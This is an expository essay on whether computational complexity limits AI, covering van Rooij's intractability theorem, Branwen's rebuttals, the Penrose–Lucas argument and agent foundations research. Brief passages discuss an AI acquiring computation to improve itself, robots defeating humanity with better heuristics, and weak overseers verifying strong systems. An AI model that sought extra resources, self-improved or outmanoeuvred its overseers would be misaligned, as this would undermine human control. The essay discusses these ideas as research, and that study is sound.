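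The limit $K$ is more important than it looks. The second statement in Perfect-vs-Chance rules out only programs of up to $k$ bits, so a longer program might still predict well. If the learning method could output longer programs, its success would no longer reveal which statement is true. An engineer can often afford far more memory than the smallest adequate program needs, and the theorem doesn't show that learning remains hard then. Applebaum and colleagues' result suggests that this would be difficult to prove from P ≠ NP. (If one-way functions exist, some sources are unlearnable whatever the size limit, but that is a stronger assumption.)

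Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias leads to a more basic problem. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the actual distribution of human behaviour and some fixed program reproduces it, then there is a trivial "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write that program, but it exists, so the learning problem can't be NP-hard unless P equals NP. To get a hardness theorem, one would have to define a family of possible human-like distributions and require a single method to learn all of them.

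The formal standard is also so low that trivial programs can meet it on real human behaviour. Suppose that behaviours are replies of up to 100 characters. There are around $10^{240}$ such replies, so even if $10^{100}$ of them suit a given situation, the chance level is practically zero. A program that always replies "Sorry, I'm not sure" then beats chance by a percentage point if its reply is appropriate in slightly more than one situation in a hundred. The theorem therefore can't imply that every AI system falls below this standard. The same approach doesn't work in the proof, because a behaviour there is a single bit and a constant answer may be right only half the time.

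Children are another counterexample. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain carries out a feasible procedure that leads to human behaviour. A child has more than a list of samples, since it has genes and can interact with people, but the theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, with any built-in knowledge. Finding such a method may well be the hard part, as van Rooij and colleagues might reply, but their theorem is about running a learning method and doesn't estimate how hard it is to invent one.

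Elsewhere in the same paper, van Rooij and colleagues recommend a better response when a theory of cognition requires solving an intractable problem, which is to look for the smallest revision that makes the theory tractable. For AI-by-Learning, this would mean asking which features of human behaviour make it learnable.

Their weaker claim, that something possible in principle may be infeasible in practice, is correct. Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. They also hold that a claim of inevitability needs a proof that a tractable procedure exists, which may be fair if "inevitable" means "certain". But a forecast that engineers will probably succeed can be based on the engineers' track record, just as chip designers rely on 3SAT solvers without proof that the next formula will be easy.

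According to the reference list in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), Guerzhoy's reply has since come out in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still say that AI systems "cannot scale".

### Typical inputs and good enough answers

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, considers complexity theory a sturdier basis for judging AI than intuitions about intelligence. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in denying that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability, since everyone who uses encryption relies on a problem being hard in practice. But hardness in Adams's sense is a property of precisely defined problems, and few of the tasks people want AI to do are precisely defined.

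In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen goes through the main difficulties with the argument that most tasks requiring intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so even a very capable AI could solve only slightly larger problems than humans can, with only slightly greater consequences.

His first objection is that such theorems are usually about exact solutions in the worst case. In the travelling salesperson problem, programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. These programs succeed partly because, on a map, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With arbitrary distances, it is NP-hard to guarantee a route within any fixed factor of the shortest.

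Good performance on typical inputs is less reassuring when an opponent chooses the inputs. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is usually fast but takes about $n^2$ steps on certain lists of $n$ items. Branwen notes that attackers can exploit this to overload a server. An AI system that faces adversaries may likewise meet the worst case more often than it would by chance.

Open mathematical questions may also be harder than typical ones, since mathematicians have already answered the easier ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues that resolving open questions is inherently difficult. But a theorem about proving statements in general doesn't show which open questions are out of reach.

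Typical problems could become easy while those designed to be hard stay hard. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the name "Optiland" for a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but where codes remain unbroken. Such a world is consistent with what theorists know, because secure codes need only some problems to be hard on average.

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues applies even to very rough approximations, whereas hardness theorems usually apply only to exact answers. Its weakness is that it is about the worst possible source of data.

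### Growth rates and fixed sizes

Complexity classes describe how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, but any real machine faces only inputs of limited size. Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) applies this distinction to the question of whether a machine could hold a human conversation. There are only finitely many conversations of a given length, so a giant table could in principle list a sensible reply for every point in each of them. For 1,000-character conversations in a 30-symbol alphabet, the table would need up to about $10^{1477}$ entries. Anyone who denies that a machine could hold such a conversation must therefore mean that no reasonably small and fast machine could.

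This clarifies the question but doesn't make a proof much easier. Theorists find it very hard to prove that any specific function needs a large circuit, and a conversation of fixed length doesn't belong to any complexity class.

The argument from evolution in Guerzhoy's 2026 paper has a similar difficulty. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P differs from NP, he argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. But the computation needed might grow exponentially with the complexity of the organism and still be feasible at the complexity of a human, given billions of years and enormous populations. The argument does show that "intractable" can't simply mean "impossible on Earth".

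Branwen points out that, at a fixed problem size, two agents bound by the same growth rate can still differ greatly in speed, because complexity classes ignore constant factors. He suggests that better hardware and code could let an AI handle problems several times larger. Whether this is true depends on the growth rate. A computer that is a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times as large if the problem takes $n^2$ steps, but only about 20 more variables if it takes $2^n$ steps. Extra speed therefore adds little for problems that take $2^n$ steps, and on this point the argument he is attacking is correct.

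The computer scientist and author Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since $\sqrt{2}/2$ is about 0.7. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor, and that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed, while a capable agent would acquire more. But copying alone brings no improvement, and more computation helps only as long as the AI can obtain it faster than the difficulty grows. Neither of them has measured how quickly the difficulty grows, and no theorem in complexity theory gives that rate.

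### The formal problem and the intended one

Complexity limits are most likely to constrain an agent in cryptography, but a secure cipher protects only against attacks on the cipher itself. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency obtained secret messages by stealing keys, tapping cables and planting flaws in software, without solving the mathematical problems that protect them. Intelligence helps an agent find such workarounds, and a theorem about factoring doesn't rule them out. But a workaround doesn't always exist. If someone encrypts a file properly and then destroys the key, breaking the cipher may be the only option.

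Complexity theory also does not determine how much an agent gains from being slightly better, which depends on the task. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Their ratings imply an expected score of 94% per game for Komodo. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. A modest advantage can therefore become overwhelming in a repeated contest. But errors can also accumulate, so a plan with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only about 37% of the time.

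Aaronson observes, in a passage Branwen quotes, that any limit from P ≠ NP would plausibly apply to human brains as well. To defeat humanity, robots wouldn't need fast algorithms for all NP problems, only heuristics that are imperfect but better than ours. P ≠ NP therefore doesn't imply that humans are safe, but this argument leaves open how much better than ours such heuristics could become.

### The Penrose–Lucas argument

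An earlier attempt to limit machines by theorem used logic instead of complexity. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994 argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. The argument runs as follows:

1. The statements that a program can prove are the theorems of some formal system $F$.
2. If $F$ is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence $G$ that is true but that $F$ can't prove.
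3. A human mathematician can see that $G$ is true.
4. So no such program can match a human mathematician.

The second step is Gödel's theorem, which nobody seriously disputes, but the third step contains a mistake. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ itself can prove this conditional. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician must also know that $F$ is consistent, which may be impossible if $F$ is as complicated as a human mind. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms for arithmetic that he believed were sound, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction.

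*Paradigms for computation* quotes a conclusion of Penrose's that is more careful than the popular version: "Mathematicians are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". They could still be using a sound procedure that they cannot know is sound, or one that sometimes goes wrong. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose thinks cognition may be computational in some sense, but not in a way that a Turing machine can reproduce. The Gödelian argument is still in use, for example in Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), which cites Lucas and Penrose in its case against treating the mind as a computer.

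Some people took Gödel's theorem to mean that a machine can't come up with new axioms. In *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth thinks they made this mistake because they imagined a computer as a fixed set of instructions that runs in isolation and prints its results. Mathematicians learn from the world and choose axioms partly to describe what they find there, and a machine with a rich supply of data could do so too. Wyeth prefers the explanation that logicians didn't study learning, especially algorithms that are allowed to fail sometimes. He had first guessed that they underestimated the role of input, but found this unsatisfying because Turing's universal machine already takes whole programs as input.

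This helps explain why a correct theorem was such a poor guide to what computers would be able to do, but it doesn't by itself refute Lucas and Penrose. If the world that supplies the data is computable, the machine and its surroundings form one larger program, and Gödel's theorem applies to that program. But the theorem would apply equally to a mathematician who learns from the same world, so it still gives humans no advantage over machines.

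## How do agent foundations researchers work under this uncertainty?

In July 2025 Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist planning a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, asked online what he should teach. Someone suggested Vingean reflection, which concerns an agent's trust in a more capable successor. That suggestion led one researcher to question how much the field could achieve, since understanding how to reason under computational limits might be as hard as much of complexity theory, and therefore much too ambitious to finish before AI reaches human level. Time pressure also affects how people work. By mid-2025 Wyeth thought human-level AI would probably not arrive within a few years, but he considered it likely enough that he began publishing safety research quickly instead of aiming for academic success.

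More encouragingly, Barak pointed out that the question of how a weak agent can verify what a strong one does is close to his own field's work on interactive proofs and delegated computation. Suppose a powerful machine returns $C$ as the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices $A$ and $B$. Checking this by multiplying them again with the school method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test, which is to pick a random list $x$ of a thousand 0s and 1s and compare $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. This takes about three million multiplications. If $C$ is wrong, each test detects the error with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

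Freivalds's test doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it requires an exact statement of what makes an answer correct, and nobody has such a statement for "act in people's interests".

### How hard is the whole problem?

The researcher in Barak's discussion wondered whether the field's problems might be complete for some well-known complexity class. Proving this would require choosing a formal task for a limited reasoner and reducing every problem in the class to it. Theorists have already done so for planning with partial observations, which is PSPACE-complete. This hardness limits what the agent can do, but people can still prove theorems about the agent, just as they proved that chess on large boards is hard.

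The difficulty is worse when the theorem researchers want would itself settle an open question. Proving how well efficient programs can predict typical efficient sources, for example, would also settle whether one-way functions exist.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this uncertainty by proving that a reasoner does as well as every efficient algorithm, without determining how well those algorithms do. Logical induction has a guarantee of this form. So does Hirahara and Nanashima's family of predictors, which includes a good one for every source that some efficient algorithm predicts well. Neither result depends on a conjecture, but either guarantee may be weak. For example, even the best efficient predictor does no better than random guessing on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

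Complexity theorists have been choosing problems under similar conditions for decades, and Barak's correspondents disagreed about what to learn from them. One wanted the course to teach barriers to alignment modelled on the natural proofs barrier, which rules out a whole family of approaches. One such barrier would be that no method can work if it requires first watching a fully superhuman AI, because people may get only one chance to make such a system safe. Another participant replied that hardly any complexity theorists now attack P versus NP directly. They work on related problems that probably have to be solved first, and he thought alignment researchers were right to do the same. The analogy is imperfect because the barriers in complexity theory are theorems, while those in alignment are so far only informal arguments.

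### Leaving computation out

One strategy is to study only the problems that would remain if computing power were unlimited. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that traditional models treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. AIXI, for example, is like a person playing a video game. The player sends commands and watches the screen, but nothing in the game can physically affect them. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so the world can damage it, copy it or change its code.

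Wyeth argues that some of these difficulties have nothing to do with limited computation, because an agent with unlimited computing power would still need to consider that something might rewrite its code. His series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations* starts from the thesis that researchers should state AIXI's supposed failures as theorems within AIXI theory. He expects that many of the failures can be repaired within that theory or never arise in practice.

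An example from Nate Soares shows how easily the two kinds of difficulty get mixed up. A box holds ten prizes and allows each agent one. An agent could get all ten by reversing a hash (a scrambling function), but this takes so much computation that the agent's hardware heats up, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects heat. Soares argues that AIXI can't handle this, because it doesn't represent its thoughts as computed by hardware. Wyeth doubts that the example works, because a practical approximation of AIXI would learn from experience that some computations are followed by heat, insofar as it controls which ones it runs.

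The most obvious way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. People usually assumed this would fail, but nobody seemed to have proved it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it in about the simplest environment possible, where each observation copies the agent's last action. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn this rule. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct observations falls towards 0. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its mixture always gives some weight to the copying environment.

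The failure occurs because each hypothesis must predict the actions as well as the observations. A program that contains the copying rule but treats the actions as coin flips loses half its weight with each action. Another program that predicts the actions better can outweigh it, even while getting the observations wrong. The ideal hypothesis would combine the copying rule with joint AIXI's own predictions of the actions. But these predictions are only limit computable, so the combination isn't one of Solomonoff's hypotheses.

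Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this for every deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Researchers don't know whether it also works when the environment is random. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions itself, so the negative result may not affect a real agent.

With a reflective oracle the ideal hypothesis becomes available. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses this to study incomplete models, which make predictions about some parts of a sequence and none about the rest. To test a predictor $\xi$ against an incomplete model, she builds a rival that follows the model wherever it makes a prediction and copies $\xi$ everywhere else. A program with access to the oracle can compute this rival, so $\xi$ dominates it. Hence, for any sequence $\alpha$ and any length $n$,

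$$\sum_{t \le n} \log_2 \frac{\nu(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})}{\xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})} \;\le\; K_\xi(\nu) + C,$$

where $\nu$ is the rival, $K_\xi(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it from $\xi$'s predictions, and $C$ is a constant. Wherever the model is silent, the two predictions are equal and add nothing to the sum.

Suppose the model is that every even bit repeats the bit before it, and that the right-hand side is 100. Each time $\xi$ assigns a higher probability to the wrong value of an even bit, the sum grows by more than 1, so this happens fewer than 100 times in the whole infinite sequence. The odd bits can form any sequence, even an uncomputable one. Kusum also covers models that give only a range for each probability, and proves that if the range is always correct, $\xi$'s predictions almost surely approach that range.

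These results are clear-cut and don't depend on any conjecture. The main objection is that the strategy leaves out too much. AIXI has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so its theory offers little guidance on when to use one. Wyeth admits that he no longer expects the theory to address such problems directly, though he thinks studying approximations of AIXI may help. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* concedes that even the reflective version has no clear account of how an agent would improve itself.

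More fundamentally, the theory may have nothing to describe, because every embedded agent in a universe with limited computation is limited too. Wyeth notes that the result of giving an agent more and more computing power might depend on whether its power or its environment's grows faster. Self-reference remains difficult even with unlimited computation. Wyeth's theorem that self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour broke down because the agent may undervalue actions that it doesn't expect to take.

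### Building tractability into the theory

Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and revised it in 2023. It also starts from AIXI, but it lists limited computation as the first problem to solve. She wants a prior rich enough to describe the real world that still lets an agent act almost optimally in feasible time. Capping the running time of Solomonoff's programs usually gives an agent that is computable but far too slow. She suspects this is because a time limit is unrelated to how a program is built from its parts.

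Kosoy proposes instead a "frugal" compositional language that can describe only environments that are easy to plan in. Suppose a world contains 20 objects with 10 possible states each. A planning method that lists every state of the world would have to handle $10^{20}$ of them. If the objects don't affect each other, describing each one separately takes only 200 states in total. One candidate language has two operations, one that places independent parts side by side and one that arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. According to Kosoy, for any environment described this way, a program can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. This isn't true of short descriptions in general, as the network of queues shows.

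A prior of this kind is bound to leave out the truth, since the real world contains things too complex for the agent to simulate, such as other agents. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem. Each hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can thus describe the regularities the agent understands and leave everything else unspecified. Kosoy's incomplete models serve a similar purpose, but her predictor is a single ordinary probability distribution and needs an oracle to compute it.

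Kosoy measures an agent's success by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. When mistakes can be irreversible, no agent can guarantee low regret, and computing the best policy can be NP-hard even if the agent could be in only a few simple environments. Ruling out such mistakes removes both problems in small environments, because the agent can explore until it knows which environment it is in and then plan for that one alone.

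What Kosoy calls password guessing games remain a problem. An agent has to find a secret password by trial and error, much like looking for the one rewarding button in a million, so its regret can't be bounded by a polynomial in the environment's complexity. Kosoy proposes treating the password as random and comparing the agent with one that knows the rules but not the password. Making this precise requires separating the structured information in an environment from the random information, which Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't do.

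Another of her ideas is an agent that can run any program and observe its output, and so learn about computation by trial and error. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent could safely learn to plan better even in a world where other experiments are dangerous.

Much of this is still a plan. The compositional languages were candidate starting points in 2023, and researchers have since proved more about incomplete hypotheses than about computing time. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy broadly characterized which classes of set-valued hypotheses an agent can learn, but they did not analyze how long the learning algorithms take to run. Kosoy has since written that the agenda has more open problems ready to work on than researchers available.

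Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism more promising the more he looks into it. But it works by inventing algorithms with provably good properties, and he worries that a superintelligent system might have found better ones. In that case, a theory of the best algorithms people have found so far may not describe the system, unless its designers built it from the theory.

Readers of the agenda also disagree about whether it can be finished in time. One argued that if AI systems soon automate alignment research, someone has to know which problems to give them, and Kosoy has written those problems down. Another thought that safety research in the AIXI setting was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research. If the first reader is right, the worry in Barak's discussion is somewhat less serious, because people only need to finish formulating the questions.

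### Finding the best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that designers should look for the best program for the machine they have, rather than the best action. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program on the same machine would achieve a higher expected reward in the environments the agent is meant for. This definition makes sense whether or not P equals NP, because a machine with fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

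Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters and must choose a bin for each one before a deadline. Suppose it has a fast method of reading addresses that takes one second and is right 80% of the time, and a slow method that takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. The deadline is equally likely to come after two seconds or five. The slow method alone sorts 47.5% of letters correctly, since half the time it doesn't finish. The fast method alone gets 80%. Running the fast method and then the slow one gets 87.5%, the best possible with these two methods. Russell and Subramanian also show how to construct the best sequence from a larger collection of methods.

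They also define a more forgiving standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a fixed $k$ such that, on a machine $k$ times as fast, the program does at least as well as the best program on the original machine for all sufficiently hard problems. A program can meet this standard without knowing its deadline. It can try a method with a budget of one second, then start again with two, four, eight and so on, always keeping the latest finished answer. If the deadline comes after 100 seconds, the 32-second attempt has finished. In general, the latest finished attempt had at least about a quarter of the available time, so a computer four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

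The approach works well when someone supplies the methods to choose from. Without such a list, the designer has to search far more options, because one kilobyte of memory can hold about $10^{2466}$ different programs. To prove that one program is the best, the designer must prove that no other program does better, and theorists can hardly ever prove lower bounds of this kind. Wyeth remarks that a complete theory of this sort would contain something like the best program for every physical machine, and that even an approximate version seems to solve AI in practice, which he considers a lot to ask of a theory.

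### Reasoning from an explicit conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, states a conjecture exactly and then works out what would follow, as cryptographers commonly do. ARC wants formal explanations of what neural networks do, partly so that people can tell when a network behaves well for an unusual reason. Finding such explanations is hopeless if networks can have striking properties for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have an explanation. In February 2025, ARC's Eric Neyman published a version of this idea for circuits, *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

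It concerns reversible circuits, whose output always determines their input. Such a circuit $C$, with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly $10^{-445}$. If a circuit has the property anyway, there ought to be a reason.

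The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker, given a circuit and a proposed explanation, behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property $P$, the checker accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation.

The 99% is essential because if the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt. As the conjecture is stated, an explanation only has to identify some structure that random circuits almost never have, so it doesn't need to be a proof.

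The conjecture would be true if NP equaled coNP, because the explanations could then be ordinary proofs. Refuting it would therefore prove P ≠ NP, so nobody is likely to refute it soon. It can still become less credible, for example if someone finds a family of circuits that have the property for no apparent reason. In an October 2025 paper, John Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version for neural networks. They showed that wide networks with random parameters have nearly independent outputs if their activation function (the rule by which each unit responds to its input) is nonlinear and averages to zero. Such networks could take the place of the random circuits.

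If the conjecture is true, an explanation exists, but it may be very hard to find. ARC's approach therefore also needs a practical way to produce explanations. Still, the conjecture has an advantage over an informal hope that networks are understandable, because it is precise enough for researchers to see which part of the plan depends on it.

### Do learned systems have a theory?

Parts of Wyeth's *Paradigms for computation* go against the intuition behind ARC's conjecture. He sees no reason why every truth about computation should have a fundamental explanation instead of an incidental one. He argues that a trained neural network is more like an enormous circuit than a program, and theorists can prove very little about circuits. Wyeth suspects that some compact circuits work for reasons that depend on mathematics centuries away, or that have no concise proof.

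He is more hopeful about explaining how training finds networks that generalise to new data. But training is a search through the space of circuits, so not understanding that space could hinder this work too. He also doubts that a theory of logical uncertainty would explain practical heuristics, because he has never seen one lead to a program that tops the benchmarks on a practical problem.

Several commenters thought he was giving up too early. One blamed learning theory's poor record on complexity theory, which is still immature and mostly conjecture, and which usually assumes the worst case. We can learn almost nothing about networks trained on real data from a bound that must hold for every possible data source. This commenter would instead study learners that favour simple solutions. Another also objected to worst-case analysis, citing quicksort and the simplex method for linear programming.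 A third would mostly ignore networks' internals and look for general statements about their behaviour.

Some evidence supports the commenter who wants to study simplicity. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved the first generalisation bounds for large language models that are better than guessing, using the fact that the trained models can be greatly compressed. These bounds are still far from the models' actual performance. They also show only that a model will do well on new text from the same source, while Wyeth's doubts are mainly about how the model works.

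Wyeth and ARC could both be right. ARC's conjecture allows explanations of any polynomial length, so an explanation of a network with a trillion parameters might run to trillions of symbols. A computer could check an explanation that is too long for any person to read. Such a check would be enough for some uses in alignment, such as guaranteeing that a network never takes a certain action, but it wouldn't give anyone the kind of understanding the field's founders had in mind.

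### If someone settled whether one-way functions exist

The unbounded theories would hardly change. Legg's theorem and every theorem about reflective oracles would still hold. The definition of bounded optimality would also stay the same, although the best program for a given machine might turn out to be much better or worse than people now expect.

Kosoy's agenda depends more on whether one-way functions exist. If they do, every feasible prior must fail on some efficient environments, so some restricted language is unavoidable. A proof that they exist would also establish P ≠ NP. Because planning around irreversible mistakes is NP-hard, it would then have no efficient exact method, without any further assumption. If one-way functions don't exist, an agent could predict most of the efficient sources well without a special language, though it might still need one to plan.

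If P equals NP, one-way functions don't exist, and ARC's no-coincidence conjecture would be true but no longer interesting, because the checker could test for the property without any explanation. If P and NP differ, the conjecture would remain open whether or not one-way functions exist.

Some methods for verifying results with little computation, the subject of Barak's comparison, would fail if there were no one-way functions. Freivalds's test and the classical interactive proofs would still work, because they rely on no unproven assumption. But many of the most practical schemes for checking delegated work, which let a machine attach a very short certificate to a very long computation, rely on cryptography to prevent the machine from certifying a false result. A discovery that made universal prediction feasible would break these schemes at the same time as it gave people more powerful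 predictors to check.
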